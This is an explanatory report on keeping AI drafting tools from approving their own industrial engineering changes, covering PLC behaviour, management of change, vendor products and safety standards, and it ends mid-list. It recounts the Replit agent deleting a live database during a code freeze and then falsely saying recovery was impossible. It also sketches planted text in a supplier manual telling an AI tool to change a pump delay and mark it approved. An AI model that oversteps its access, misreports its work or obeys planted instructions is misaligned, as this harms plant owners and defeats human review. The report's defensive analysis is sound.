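# Separating drafting from approval when AI tools take part in industrial engineering changes

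## What is an engineering change in a plant, and who normally makes it?

An engineering change alters the programs, settings or screens that a plant uses to control its equipment. It can be as large as the logic for a new production line or as small as a single timer setting. Engineers and technicians have traditionally written these changes in the controller manufacturer's software. AI tools now write controller code, operator screens and device configurations in the same software. The practical problem is how to let these tools draft freely while ensuring that nothing reaches a controller until someone else has reviewed and approved it.

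These machines belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US standards institute NIST, describes the basic arrangement as a loop in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator such as a valve or motor acts on the result. The controller is very often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a control program and sets outputs.

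### How a controller runs its program

A PLC runs the same program repeatedly while it is switched on, and engineers call each pass a scan. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) divides the scan into four stages. The PLC first copies all its inputs into memory at once, so that the values the program reads don't change during the scan. It then executes the program in order and stores the results in a second area of memory. It copies those results to the outputs that drive the valves and motors only after the program has finished. Finally, it handles background tasks such as network traffic and diagnostics before starting over. A scan typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds.

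This makes a line of PLC code hard to judge on its own. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of PLC programs written by language models, points out that the order of assignments can affect later statements in the same scan. Some blocks of code also remember values from one scan to the next, and timers depend on how much time has passed. According to Rockwell Automation's *Execution rules*, a controller whose cycle overruns its set time keeps running but raises a flag, and the application no longer runs in real time. Added code can therefore lengthen the cycle and disturb the timing of parts that nobody changed.

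Here is an example, invented, to which later sections will return. A plant has two production lines, each with a pump and its own PLC. Running without liquid can damage a pump, so the PLC on line 1 stops its pump after 5 seconds without flow. In Structured Text, one of the standard PLC languages, the logic might read:

```
NoFlowTimer(IN := PumpRunning AND NOT FlowDetected, PT := T#5s);
IF NoFlowTimer.Q THEN PumpCommand := FALSE; END_IF;
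```

The first line runs a timer while the pump is on and the sensor detects no flow. The second switches the pump off once the timer reaches 5 seconds. With a 10-millisecond scan, that takes about 500 scans in a row without flow, and a single scan with flow resets the timer to zero.

At start-up, the liquid sometimes takes longer than 5 seconds to reach the sensor, and the pump stops unnecessarily. An engineer asks to extend the wait to 8 seconds. The line 1 pump tolerates 12 seconds without flow, so 8 seconds is within its limit. The similar pump on line 2 tolerates only 6 seconds.

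### The workstation and what an engineer can change with it

Engineers do this work on an engineering workstation, the computer and software with which they edit a controller's program and load it onto the controller. The workstation also translates the program, so what the controller holds differs from the text the engineer read on the screen. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on control logic, reports that Siemens S7 software turns source code into a proprietary bytecode that the PLC interprets, while CODESYS, a programming package from an independent maker, produces machine code directly.

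Anyone with access to such a workstation has most of what they need to rewrite a plant's logic. MITRE's *Program Download* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, now includes a 2026 campaign in which a group called CyberAv3ngers used the ordinary Rockwell, Schneider and Siemens programming software to delete logic and tamper with alarms and operator screens.

The files within an engineer's reach go well beyond programs. An engineering artifact is any file that defines how the plant is controlled, and the usual ones are:

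- controller programs, including the interlocks that stop one machine when another fails
- setpoint tables, which hold target temperatures, pressures, speeds and delays
- operator screens, from which staff watch the process and adjust it
- alarm lists, with the limit at which each alarm sounds
- device configurations, such as which sensor connects to which input, or how often the controller runs each task
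- programs for safety controllers, whose job is to bring the process to a safe state when the normal controls have failed

The same number can be stored in several of these places. In the pump example, the 5 seconds is in the program, so changing it means editing code. If the designer had put it in a setpoint table with a field on the operator screen, an operator might be able to change it during a shift without opening the workstation software.

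### Download and online edit

An engineer can load a modified program into a PLC in two ways. A full download stops the running program and replaces all of it, while an online edit replaces only the changed parts as the controller keeps running.

Makers of programming software, including ABB, recommend a download over an online change. Beckhoff's *Updating the PLC project on the PLC* explains that a download stops and reinitialises the program, so it begins from a defined state. After an extensive online change, nobody can reliably predict what the program will do. CODESYS's *Command*, the manual entry for online changes, warns of damage to the plant and "injury or death of personnel". One reason it gives is that the machine keeps its current state, so start-up routines do not run. A machine that normally finds its zero position when the program starts will not do so after an online change,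 and new code that depends on that step may misbehave.

Online edits are still attractive because a download requires a stop, and Stouffer and colleagues note that plants must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Rockwell Automation's *Online Edits* describes online editing as a way to modify a running system without interrupting production, and advises validating and documenting the edits first. For safety controllers, Rockwell Automation's *Edit a Safety Application* limits online edits to minor modifications, such as setpoint changes. Going from 5 seconds to 8 is a very minor modification, and many engineers would make it online.

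Even then, a change can be in an intermediate state that a newcomer would not expect. In Rockwell's software, a pending edit exists only on the workstation. Once the engineer accepts it, the controller runs the new logic as a test edit but keeps the old version in memory until the engineer makes the edit permanent or cancels it. Rockwell also cautions that the controller evaluates certain parameters only once, so a new value can be in the controller but not take effect until someone switches the controller out of run mode and back.

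CODESYS requires a full download, rather than an online change, after a change to the task configuration, the alarm database or the tree of connected devices.

### An ordinary change, from request to record

Plants handle engineering changes through management of change, the formal process for proposing, assessing, authorising, installing and recording a change. Some do so because the law requires it. *Understand Process Hazards to Manage Change Safely*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes the purpose of the process as keeping a change from inadvertently introducing new hazards or raising existing risks without anyone knowing.

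Some old evidence supports the worry. *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analyses failures of control systems. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of the 34 incidents analysed, compared with 44% for inadequate specification. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, so the percentages are no guide to present rates.

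AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change* reduces the practice to four parts: recognising that something is a change, evaluating its hazards, deciding whether to allow it, and following up. Plants divide the work more finely than that. Job titles vary, and at a small site one person may fill several of the roles, but an ordinary change goes roughly like this:

1. An operator, maintenance technician or process engineer requests the change and gives the reason. For the pump, that would be a list of the false stops.
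2. A controls engineer drafts it on a workstation, starting from a copy of the program that the controller is supposed to be running.
3. A process safety specialist leads the hazard assessment, with help from someone who knows the equipment. The question here is how long the pump can run without flow. On line 1 the answer is 12 seconds, and a delay of 8 leaves a margin of 4. In the procedure that Control Global's *Managing Change to Follow OSHA-PSM Standard* reports, the people who look for risks are independent of whoever made the request, and they also list the safety documents that may need amending.
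4. Other engineers review the draft. What people call "the review" is really the sum of many, as AIChE observes elsewhere: safety, technical, operational, maintenance and more. A second controls engineer reads the code, and a maintenance engineer might ask what three more seconds without liquid will do to the pump's seals.
5. A manager or senior engineer with authority over that equipment authorises the change or refuses it. What exactly that person approves turns out to matter a good deal.
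6. A controls engineer or technician installs it, at a moment agreed with the control room. MITRE advises that controllers accept downloads and online edits only from certain users, and names engineers and field technicians as examples.
7. The installer and an operator test it on the plant. They need to see the pump start without a false stop, and they also need to see it stop after 8 seconds when flow really is absent. Stouffer and colleagues want thorough testing before installation as well.
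8. The controls engineer records the result, and the area supervisor tells the other shifts. OSHA's *Management of Change System Guidelines*, an outline on the US workplace safety regulator's site, lists both updating the records and informing personnel. For safety programs Rockwell asks engineers to document the authorisation, the impact analysis, the execution, the tests and the revision.

The baseline is the recorded, approved version of the program that should be running on a given controller now. Each controller has its own, so line 1 and line 2 have separate baselines even if their programs look almost the same. A controller may be running something other than its baseline if, for example, a technician made an online edit one night and never filed it.

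The diff is the exact set of differences between the baseline and the proposed version. For the pump, it should contain one change, from `T#5s` to `T#8s`, and anything else needs an explanation. Tools vary in how much detail they show. Beckhoff's basic comparison between workstation and controller gives short notices, such as that a declaration has changed. A line-by-line comparison is possible only if someone has also stored the source code on the controller beforehand.

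A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file changes. It identifies an exact version of the file but doesn't show whether that version is any good. Many controllers use simpler checksums for this purpose, but MITRE recommends cryptographic hashes such as SHA-2 because two different programs can have the same checksum.

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person or account can both make a change and authorise it. In the list above, the controls engineer who drafts the new delay cannot also authorise it. An engineer who has misread the request will probably misread it again when checking the work. The rule does not prevent mistakes caused by something neither person knows, such as the line 2 pump's lower tolerance.

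### What a wrong line does

Suppose a programmer gets one line wrong in a payroll system, and some people receive the wrong amount. Once someone notices, the programmer corrects the line, and the office reruns the payroll and recovers the difference. This is unpleasant and sometimes expensive, but the office can still get the correct result because the old data still exist.

Suppose the 8-second delay ends up on line 2. Perhaps nothing happens for weeks, because flow arrives normally. Then a valve sticks, and the pump runs without liquid for 2 seconds longer than it can withstand. Restoring the old program takes minutes but doesn't repair the pump. *PLC-BinX* (2026), a study of compiled PLC programs, states that even small changes in PLC logic may directly alter the physical process. If the pump had been moving coolant or something flammable, the other losses would be greater than the loss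 of the pump.

Something close to the invented case happened at Taum Sauk in Missouri, where the power company AmerenUE pumped water up to a hilltop reservoir and released it to generate electricity. Two probes near the rim could stop the pumps if water touched them, but they also tripped when they should not have, apparently because of waves. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff of the US energy regulator, describes what followed. Someone added a 60-second delay before a wet probe would count. Someone also changed the logic so that both probes had to be wet, instead of either one. A typing error left two letters out of a name in the code for one of the two pumps, so that pump's program would never receive the probes' signals.

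On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled the reservoir. The embankment gave way and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. Nobody died, but according to Courthouse News' *Missouri Blames AmerenUE For Reservoir Collapse*, more than a billion gallons ran into a state park, washing away the caretaker's house and injuring his family of five.

The code was one of several causes, and probably not the largest. RIZZO, the engineering firm that wrote the owner's forensic report, found that the pipes holding the main level sensors had come loose, so the recorded water level was about four feet too low. The emergency probes sat above the lowest point of the wall. RIZZO concluded that the probes would likely have prevented the release if they had been at their designed height. The mistyped name made no difference that morning because the pump in question had already stopped.

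The both-probes rule made the overflow worse. FERC estimated that the water reached the lower probe, which would have stopped the remaining pump under the original either-probe logic with a 10-second delay, and kept at least another 3.6 inches of water from going over the wall. FERC found no document explaining why anyone had chosen a 60-second delay. The plant had no formal process for controlling changes to its PLC code. The person who made a change was the only one who tested it, and decided how much testing was necessary.

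## Why should an AI tool that drafts a change be unable to approve it?

Automation companies now sell AI tools that write controller code, test it and correct it before an engineer sees it. As at Taum Sauk, the drafter also does testing. The makers of these tools have written little about who decides what happens next.

### What the products do in late 2026

Siemens put its Eigen Engineering Agent on general sale on 20 April (Siemens, 2026). The agent connects to TIA Portal, the Siemens software in which engineers program controllers, draw operator screens and configure devices. Eigen can carry out tasks directly in the project, whereas an ordinary chatbot returns code for the engineer to paste in. Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, an article on a blog for PLC programmers, lists these tasks: changing existing program blocks, building screens, setting drive parameters and assigning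 network addresses. In June Siemens added the ability to generate a complete project from a plain-language description of a machine.

Siemens claims that Eigen finishes work two to five times faster than manual methods, with up to 80 percent higher "solution quality", but does not explain in the launch release how it measured quality. In November Siemens extended Eigen to PCS 7, its control system for chemical works and similar plants. Siemens initially estimates that Eigen will save 20 to 60 percent of the time spent on specific tasks there.

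Rockwell Automation (2026) plans to release FactoryTalk Conductor in the first quarter of 2027. An engineer will describe a task in ordinary language, and Conductor will coordinate several AI agents and programs to carry it out, including Studio 5000 Logix Designer, which engineers use to write and load code for Rockwell controllers. Customers will also be able to add their own agents, so what an installation can do will depend partly on agents that Rockwell did not write.

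The PLC Agent from WAGO (2026) is more limited. It is a chat window inside CODESYS that runs on an OpenAI model. It can receive the project's device tree, error messages and list of libraries, but it gets source code only if the engineer pastes it in. The engineer also copies the answer out by hand.

| Product | What the maker writes about human review | What the maker writes about loading code onto a controller |
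|---|---|---|
| Eigen for TIA Portal | Siemens: the agent repeats its work until the result is ready for review | Nothing in the April and June releases |
| Eigen for PCS 7 | Siemens: engineers review and approve all results | The agent works apart from the running plant, and engineers decide what moves to production through existing testing and approval procedures |
| FactoryTalk Conductor | Rockwell Automation (2026): engineers remain responsible for oversight, validation and critical decisions (part of a vision for the future) | Nothing in the two October releases |
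| PLC Agent | WAGO: customers should test all output before productive use | The manual contains no loading function |

Siemens' wording for PCS 7 is the clearest of these, but it still relies on the customer's existing approval procedure. None of the makers asks for the reviewer to be someone other than the person who typed the request. A Siemens page about a pilot customer has a diagram in which one engineer prompts the tool, reviews the code and imports it into the project.

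### Why the drafter should not decide

Suppose the request for the pump reads "extend the no-flow delay to 8 seconds", and the AI tool applies it to both lines because the two programs look almost the same. The tool then writes a test that cuts off the flow and checks that each pump stops after 8 seconds. The test passes, even though the line 2 pump tolerates only 6 seconds without flow, because the tool based the test on the same misreading of the request as the draft.

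Siemens emphasizes the agent's checks on its own work. According to Siemens Xcelerator Community's *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026), the agent breaks a task into steps, compares its output with the project's standards and tries again before returning anything. These checks probably remove many compile errors and missing connections, but they can't supply a fact that nobody put in the project. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, describe this problem with an assistant they built at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. They gave it the plant's signal list, labels and existing programs, but they still had to explain where the parts magazines stood and which way the conveyor ran.

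A little arithmetic shows how much a shared misreading costs. The share of changes that are wrong and get past a check is

P(wrong) × P(check misses it, given that it is wrong).

Suppose, for illustration, that one draft in 20 is wrong and an independent checker overlooks one wrong draft in ten. Then one change in 200 gets through with an error. Now suppose that in half of the wrong drafts the checker shares the misreading and so cannot notice it. Even with the same care as before, the checker now misses 55 percent of the wrong drafts, and about one change in 36 gets through with an error.

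Access rights are a separate problem, because an AI tool on a workstation commonly acts through the engineer's own account and can do whatever that account can do. LUMI's *AI agent guide*, written for users of a European supercomputer, warns that any command an agent runs executes under the user's personal account. Antomatix's *Siemens engineering Copilot* reports a similar arrangement for Eigen's predecessor, which ran with administrator rights and required the engineer's Windows user to belong to a special Siemens group. If the engineer can download to line 2, a tool with the same rights may be able to do so too. If the plant's approval system identifies people only by their login, the tool might even approve its own draft, and the approval would be recorded under the engineer's name.

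Those rights become more dangerous if someone else can steer the tool. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it may follow an instruction it finds in that material. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) demonstrated this by planting instructions in material that AI applications would later retrieve. Eigen reads uploaded documents and electrical design files, and a program's comments are text too. A supplier's manual for the pump could contain a line telling any AI tool to lengthen the delay and record the change as approved. If the tool followed that line, it would approve the bad change itself, whereas a tool that can only draft would leave a reviewer the chance to catch it.

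Programmers knew a version of this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user who lacked that permission told it to write its output to the billing file in that directory. The compiler used its own permission to do so and overwrote the billing records.

Finally, someone has to answer for the decision, and the makers of these tools have declined to. WAGO accepts no liability for the accuracy of generated output and makes the installer or operator responsible for the system's safety. Antomatix reports that Siemens does not guarantee that generated PLC code is correct and tells engineers to check it. After an accident, investigators can ask an engineer why the delay was 8 seconds and what the engineer knew about the pump. A model will produce a fluent reason on request, but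 that doesn't show that anyone weighed the pump's limit and accepted the risk.

Better models would weaken some of these arguments more than others. The argument from misreading would lose force, perhaps a lot, as tools make fewer mistakes. Inherited rights and planted text would remain a problem even with a very accurate tool, because they concern the rare cases when something goes wrong. The need for someone to answer for the decision has little to do with accuracy.

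### An older rule

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle for computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and called it separation of privilege. They wrote that a lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command.

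The same article also states the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. In a plant, this means the drafting tool should not have the right to install changes. Separation of privilege requires someone other than the drafter to approve them. A plant can easily apply one principle and forget the other. For example, the tool might have no access to the controllers while a single engineer still drafts, approves and installs every change.

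David Clark and David Wilson applied accounting practice to computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military security was mostly about secrecy, while businesses worried more about improper changes to their data. Businesses therefore let staff alter records only through certified programs and split each transaction among several people. One employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and another authorises the payment, so paying for goods that never came would take several dishonest people. Clark and Wilson's most basic rule was that someone who may create or certify such a program may not run it on production data.

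Besides preventing fraud, Clark and Wilson had another reason for dividing work among people, and it applies better to a pump timer. A computer can check whether its records agree with one another, but it usually can't check whether they match the world. Dividing the work is an indirect way to check that. The line 2 project can compile with an 8-second delay, and the program, screen and documentation can all give that number, but someone who knows the pump has to notice that it's wrong.

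Separate approval works only if the approver has knowledge that didn't come from the drafter. An approver who reads only the drafter's summary adds a signature but hardly any information.

### Confirmation is weaker than separation

Kersting and Benndorf thought about control more carefully than most vendors' publicity suggests the vendors have. Their assistant writes Structured Text for a Mitsubishi controller, and they divided its use into four levels:

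1. **Advice.** The assistant answers in text and calls no tools.
2. **Code.** It displays a program in the chat when the engineer asks for one.
3. **Compile.** The engineer sends the program to a compilation server and receives the error messages.
4. **Deploy.** The engineer explicitly confirms that the program should go to the PLC.

Each level has larger consequences than the one before, and the engineer has to start each tool action. This arrangement is meant to keep AI-written code from reaching a running machine unnoticed. It is a sensible defence against a tool that acts unasked.

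In the published example, a demonstration plant sorts metal discs by colour and adds an insert to some of them. The engineer asks the assistant for a sequence of discs and compiles the resulting code. The engineer then asks whether a black disc can also take an insert, and the assistant replies with yes and more code. The engineer compiles that too, sends it to the PLC, chooses to erase the controller's stored values and starts the run. One person makes the requests, judges the answers, decides about the stored values and confirms, with no second person in the workflow. The example also does not compare the new program with the one already running.

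Separating drafting from approval establishes that someone other than the drafter examined the change and agreed to it, whereas a confirmation window establishes only that a human wanted the installation to happen. If an engineer has selected line 2 by mistake, a confirmation window will not help much, because the engineer wants to install the program and believes it is going to line 1. The compiler will not report an error either, since `T#8s` is valid code on both controllers.

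A second approver would be excessive for a machine that pushes coloured discs off a belt, and Kersting and Benndorf present the prototype only as a demonstration on one plant. They have not yet run a quantitative evaluation, and they acknowledge that judging whether code works correctly takes hardware tests or expert review as well as compilation. But they also suggest the prototype as a model for more complex plants, such as those in the car industry, and their next steps include work across several PLCs. In those plants, the fourth level would need to change so that the engineer's click sends a request to another person. The right to install should belong to an account that neither the engineer nor the assistant can use.

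Product comparisons can also use "deployment" ambiguously. Kersting and Benndorf list it as a function of Siemens' earlier Copilot in a table of related systems, but do not explain which function they mean. Antomatix describes an engineer who pastes the Copilot's code into TIA Portal, compiles it, and downloads it after review. "Can deploy" might therefore mean that the tool loads the controller, or only that the engineer can do so from the software next to it.

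### An instruction is weaker than an access limit

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Its output then included the false statement that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and recovered it.

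Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, and the agent's later explanations of its behaviour are poor evidence of why it happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and apologised for it. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the conversation, which made a deletion less likely, but the agent's connection to the live database still allowed it to delete. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and that it was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code. Separating the databases limits the agent's access, so an agent confined to a development copy cannot delete the customer's live records even if it misunderstands a freeze.

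Engineers who use AI tools often write instructions like Lemkin's. To try out Eigen, Antomatix planted a fault in a conveyor program, asked the agent to find it and added "Do not change anything yet." That is reasonable in a test project, as is "draft only, do not download" in a plant, and the tool will probably comply nearly every time. But if the workstation account can download, the plant is relying on the model to comply with every such request. Removing that permission means the plant no longer depends on the wording of the prompt.

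### When the engineer who wrote the prompt wants to approve

The engineer can reasonably argue that reading the AI tool's code is much like reviewing a colleague's work, because the engineer did not write it. Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* describes the engineer's new job similarly, as reviewing output rather than building from scratch.

The prompt is part of the draft, because it names the controller and the value, and often the reason for the change. The engineer who wrote the prompt can catch errors that the tool added, but is badly placed to catch errors in the request itself. An engineer who asked for 8 seconds on the wrong line will see that the draft matches the request and be satisfied.

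The tool's users may also be unable to read the code it drafts. In *Engineering Copilot TIA*, a Siemens presentation on the earlier Copilot, Isoketo (2026) advertised that users had "no need to be proficient in SCL", Siemens' version of Structured Text. This helps with drafting, because a process engineer who knows the pump can now propose logic for it. But the same engineer could easily miss a line in the wrong place in the scan or a timer that never resets.

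The person who prompts the tool and the tool itself both count as drafters. The person should read the draft closely and correct any errors before submitting it, and someone else should approve it.

### When a second AI model reviews

Saltzer and Schroeder don't rule out using a second AI model as the approver, since they allowed separate programs to hold the two keys. A second model is fast, costs very little and doesn't get bored checking dozens of similar timer blocks. It may well find mistakes that a tired engineer misses.

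The second model may not be separate enough from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared many models and found that, on one leaderboard's questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Those questions were not PLC code, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to multiply the two error rates as if the models were independent.

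Buying the AI reviewer from another automation company may help less than it appears to. WAGO's assistant runs on an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud. Siemens' earlier Copilot, in the set-up that Antomatix describes, used an OpenAI model through the same cloud. A plant could therefore buy two brands and still rely on closely related models. Both models would also read the same project files, so an instruction planted there could reach both, and neither would have facts that the files omit.

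A plant can avoid most of this by letting the second model object to a change but not approve it. A wrong objection wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, and the change still goes to a person if the model finds nothing. The plant benefits from whatever the model catches without having to know how often it misses a problem. If the lack of an objection counted as approval, the plant would need to know that rate for its own code and equipment, and someone would still have to answer for the result.

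### When the site has one engineer

A small bottling plant or waterworks may have only one person who understands the controllers. Such sites are also likely customers for these tools, since Isoketo presents the Copilot as a remedy for the shortage of skilled automation engineers. Requiring a second controls engineer would either stop all changes there or lead people to use each other's passwords.

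Such a site can still keep the tool from approving or installing anything. This requires an account with fewer rights but no extra staff, and it addresses inherited rights and much of the danger from planted text. The site still has no second person to catch the engineer's own mistakes.

For many changes, the reviewer doesn't have to be a programmer. An operations manager who can't read Structured Text can still read "line 2 pump, delay from 5 to 8 seconds, manufacturer's limit 6 seconds" and reject the change. For changes to the logic itself, the site could pay the machine builder or an outside integrator to review the code remotely, or trade reviews with a sister plant. Outside review will be slower, and the reviewer won't know the site's practices.

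If nobody can be reached at night, the engineer may have to make an urgent change alone, record the reason and have someone review it within days. This is clearly weaker than approval beforehand, but it can still catch a mistake before it causes damage. In the invented line 2 case, weeks pass before the valve sticks, so a review the following Monday would have saved the pump. A later review would not help with a change that can injure someone on the first start, and a site with one engineer should not make such a change without outside help, even late at night.

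### The cost in time

One objection to this separation is that it takes time and repeats work that good tests have already done. AI has made the objection stronger, because faster drafting makes review a larger share of the job. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a change used to take 4 hours to draft and 1 hour to review. If the tool drafts five times faster, the top of Siemens' claimed range, drafting takes 48 minutes. The total falls from 5 hours to 1 hour 48 minutes, and review grows from a fifth of the time to more than half. Managers who bought the tool for speed will then look to shorten the review.

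Kevin Firouzian of CASMT, a Chinese builder of production lines, praised Eigen in Siemens' launch release for reducing handoffs between specialists. A handoff takes time, but it is also one of the few moments when someone with different knowledge looks at the work. A plant that removes handoffs in drafting therefore has more reason to keep one before installation.

The objection is partly right about testing. A good simulation will find timing faults that no reader would spot, and an approver who repeats those tests by hand is wasting an hour. But a test compares the program with an expected result, which someone has to choose. The test that checks whether the line 2 pump stops after 8 seconds works properly, but it tests the wrong requirement. The approver's time is better spent checking whether this is the right pump, where the 8 seconds came from and whether the remaining margin is acceptable.

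Plants can also shorten the review without giving it up. A safety specialist could agree once that the delay on line 1 may be anything from 5 to 10 seconds, and that the delay on line 2 must stay at 5. Later changes within that range would need only a quick check of the value and the controller. Someone other than the drafter would still have decided which delays are acceptable, with the pump's limits at hand. New logic, changes to interlocks and anything in a safety controller would still get the full hour of review.

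## What do existing rules and standards require?

A private plant that separates drafting from approval is usually doing more than the law requires. The binding rules in the United States and the European Union require companies to authorise changes or keep evidence of them, but for an ordinary controller program, none of the rules below clearly requires the approver to be someone other than the drafter. The clearest wording about a second person is in standards that most plants follow voluntarily. The official guidance on AI in plants is also voluntary.

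### Plants with hazardous chemicals

The US process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to employers whose processes hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous substances. These include the toxic and reactive chemicals listed in a mandatory appendix in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* (2017), as well as large quantities of flammable gases and liquids. The rule would not have covered the pumps at Taum Sauk, which moved only water.

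Paragraph (l) of the rule deals with management of change. As quoted in DOE's *Management of Change* (2004), part of a US Energy Department handbook, it requires written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect a covered process. The procedures must address five matters before any change. Washington Administrative Code's *Management of change*, the state's version of the rule, lists them:

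- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any modifications to operating procedures
- the time period the change needs
- the authorisation requirements

Employers must also inform and train the workers whose jobs the change affects. Companies may have to meet a second, nearly identical rule from the US environmental regulator, 40 CFR 68.75. J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, reproduces the text of that rule.

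For the pump on line 1, the first two items would cover the false stops and the 12-second limit. Under the last item, the employer must have authorisation requirements but may decide what they are. Letting the controls engineer authorise their own change would be poor procedure, but paragraph (l) doesn't expressly forbid it. The rule dates from 1992 and does not mention AI.

Paragraph (l) exempts a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Replacing a failed PLC with the same model running the same program is normally a replacement in kind. Changing a time setting from 5 seconds to 8 is not, if the specification is 5 seconds.

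AI tools make this exemption easier to misuse. Suppose an engineer asks a tool to tidy up the line 1 program without changing its behaviour, and the tool renames variables and moves a few statements. Moving statements can change the behaviour, so the new program isn't a replacement in kind just because it is supposed to do the same thing. Somebody has to confirm that it still meets the specification, which is most of the work of a review. A plant would do better to treat every rewritten program as a change.

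IEC 61511, an international standard for the process industries, is stricter, but it covers only safety instrumented systems, meaning safety controllers and their dedicated sensors and valves. It binds a plant only through a law, a contract or a regulator's expectations. US regulators, for instance, accept the American version as an example of the good engineering practice that the process safety rule requires.

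Clause 17 of its 2016 edition covers modifications. The plant must have procedures for authorising and controlling changes, analyse the effect on functional safety before starting, and obtain authorisation. The standard also requires a functional safety assessment by a team that includes at least one senior, competent person from outside the team whose work is being assessed. Someone independent therefore has to assess the change, but that person may not be the manager who authorises it, so the requirement doesn't quite separate drafter from approver. The clause doesn't mention AI, and it would cover the pump's no-flow timer only if the plant relied on that timer as a safety function.

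### The power grid

NERC, the body that writes mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, has a standard on configuration changes. The version now in force, *CIP-010-4*, binds generator owners, transmission operators and several other kinds of grid company, but only for computer systems they have classed as high or medium impact.

The company must keep a baseline for these systems, but NERC's baseline is an inventory, and is coarser than the approved program that this report calls a baseline. It records:

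- the operating system or firmware, with its version
- commercial and open-source software, with versions
- custom software
- network ports that other machines can reach
- security patches

The company must authorise and document any change that deviates from this inventory, and update the inventory within 30 days. It must identify beforehand which security controls the change could affect, and verify afterwards that they still work. For high-impact systems, it must test the change first, where technically feasible, and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

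The standard protects the grid against tampering, so its required checks concern things like network access and passwords. If a power station extended a pump delay from 5 seconds to 8, those checks wouldn't establish whether the pump can run for 8 seconds without liquid. The authorisation requirement might not even apply, since a timer value is not one of the five items it covers. The program that contains the timer value could count as custom software, but the requirement does not mention controller logic.

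NERC lists an electronic authorisation by "the individual or group with the authority to authorize the change" as an example of acceptable evidence. That individual could be the engineer who drafted the change. Neither the change-control requirements nor the monitoring requirements call for a separate approver or mention AI.

The successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, no longer generally requires the inventory. Companies will instead have to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of certain security controls, "as defined by the Responsible Entity", meaning the company itself. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), the order approving the new version in March, explains that a fixed inventory is poorly suited to the software copies of computers that companies increasingly run, which no longer sit on one particular server.

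In the new version, NERC lists "Change records authorizing systems to automate changes" among its examples of acceptable evidence. So a company can authorise an automated system once, and the system can then make many changes. This is sensible for software that creates identical virtual machines from an approved image. But the wording doesn't limit this kind of authorisation to such software, and a company could try to use it for an AI tool that writes something different each time.

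The company would still have to verify that the security controls work, and test changes to high-impact systems before installing them. NERC accepts automatically generated evidence for the verification, and logs from self-correcting systems for the testing. A company might therefore comply without anyone reading a particular change. NERC probably did not have this use in mind. A plant that wants separate approval will have to write its own, narrower rule.

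The 35-day monitoring duty in the new version applies "per system capability", so a company that can show its device, such as an older controller, cannot do what the standard requires may choose an equally effective alternative on its own. FERC worried that this would let companies excuse themselves without telling anyone. It ordered NERC to develop criteria for the exception, mandatory reporting by companies that use it and an annual summary, but did not require prior approval.

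The *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance, gives 1 July 2028 as the enforcement date for the new version. Companies may adopt the new version earlier, at 6, 12 or 18 months after FERC's order takes effect, if they notify their regional body.

### Standards with a second approver

IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems. Like IEC 61511, it is binding only when a law, regulator or contract requires it. Part 3-3, published in 2013, sets out what a control system should be able to do at each of four security levels. The highest level is meant to protect against attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills.

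Under its authorisation requirement, SR 2.1, the system must enforce permissions for software processes and devices as well as for people from the second level up. The standard doesn't discuss AI drafting tools, but an AI tool with its own account would fall under this requirement as a software process. At the fourth level, the system must also support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process. The standard's example is a setpoint change in a critical process, which is close to the pump case. The dual approval requirement excludes situations that need an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown.

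Most plants don't aim for the fourth level throughout, so few will have dual approval simply because they follow the standard. The requirement also covers only what the system can do, so a plant could buy software that supports two approvals and leave the feature switched off.

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more explicit about people. US federal agencies must use it for their own systems, while a private plant can use it as advice. Three of its controls are relevant:

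- **AC-5, separation of duties.** The organisation identifies duties that different people should perform and sets access rights to match. It chooses those duties itself, so drafting and approving controller code are separate only if it lists them.
- **CM-3, configuration change control.** The organisation reviews each proposed change of the types it has chosen to control, approves or rejects it, and keeps a record. The review must consider the effects on security and privacy.
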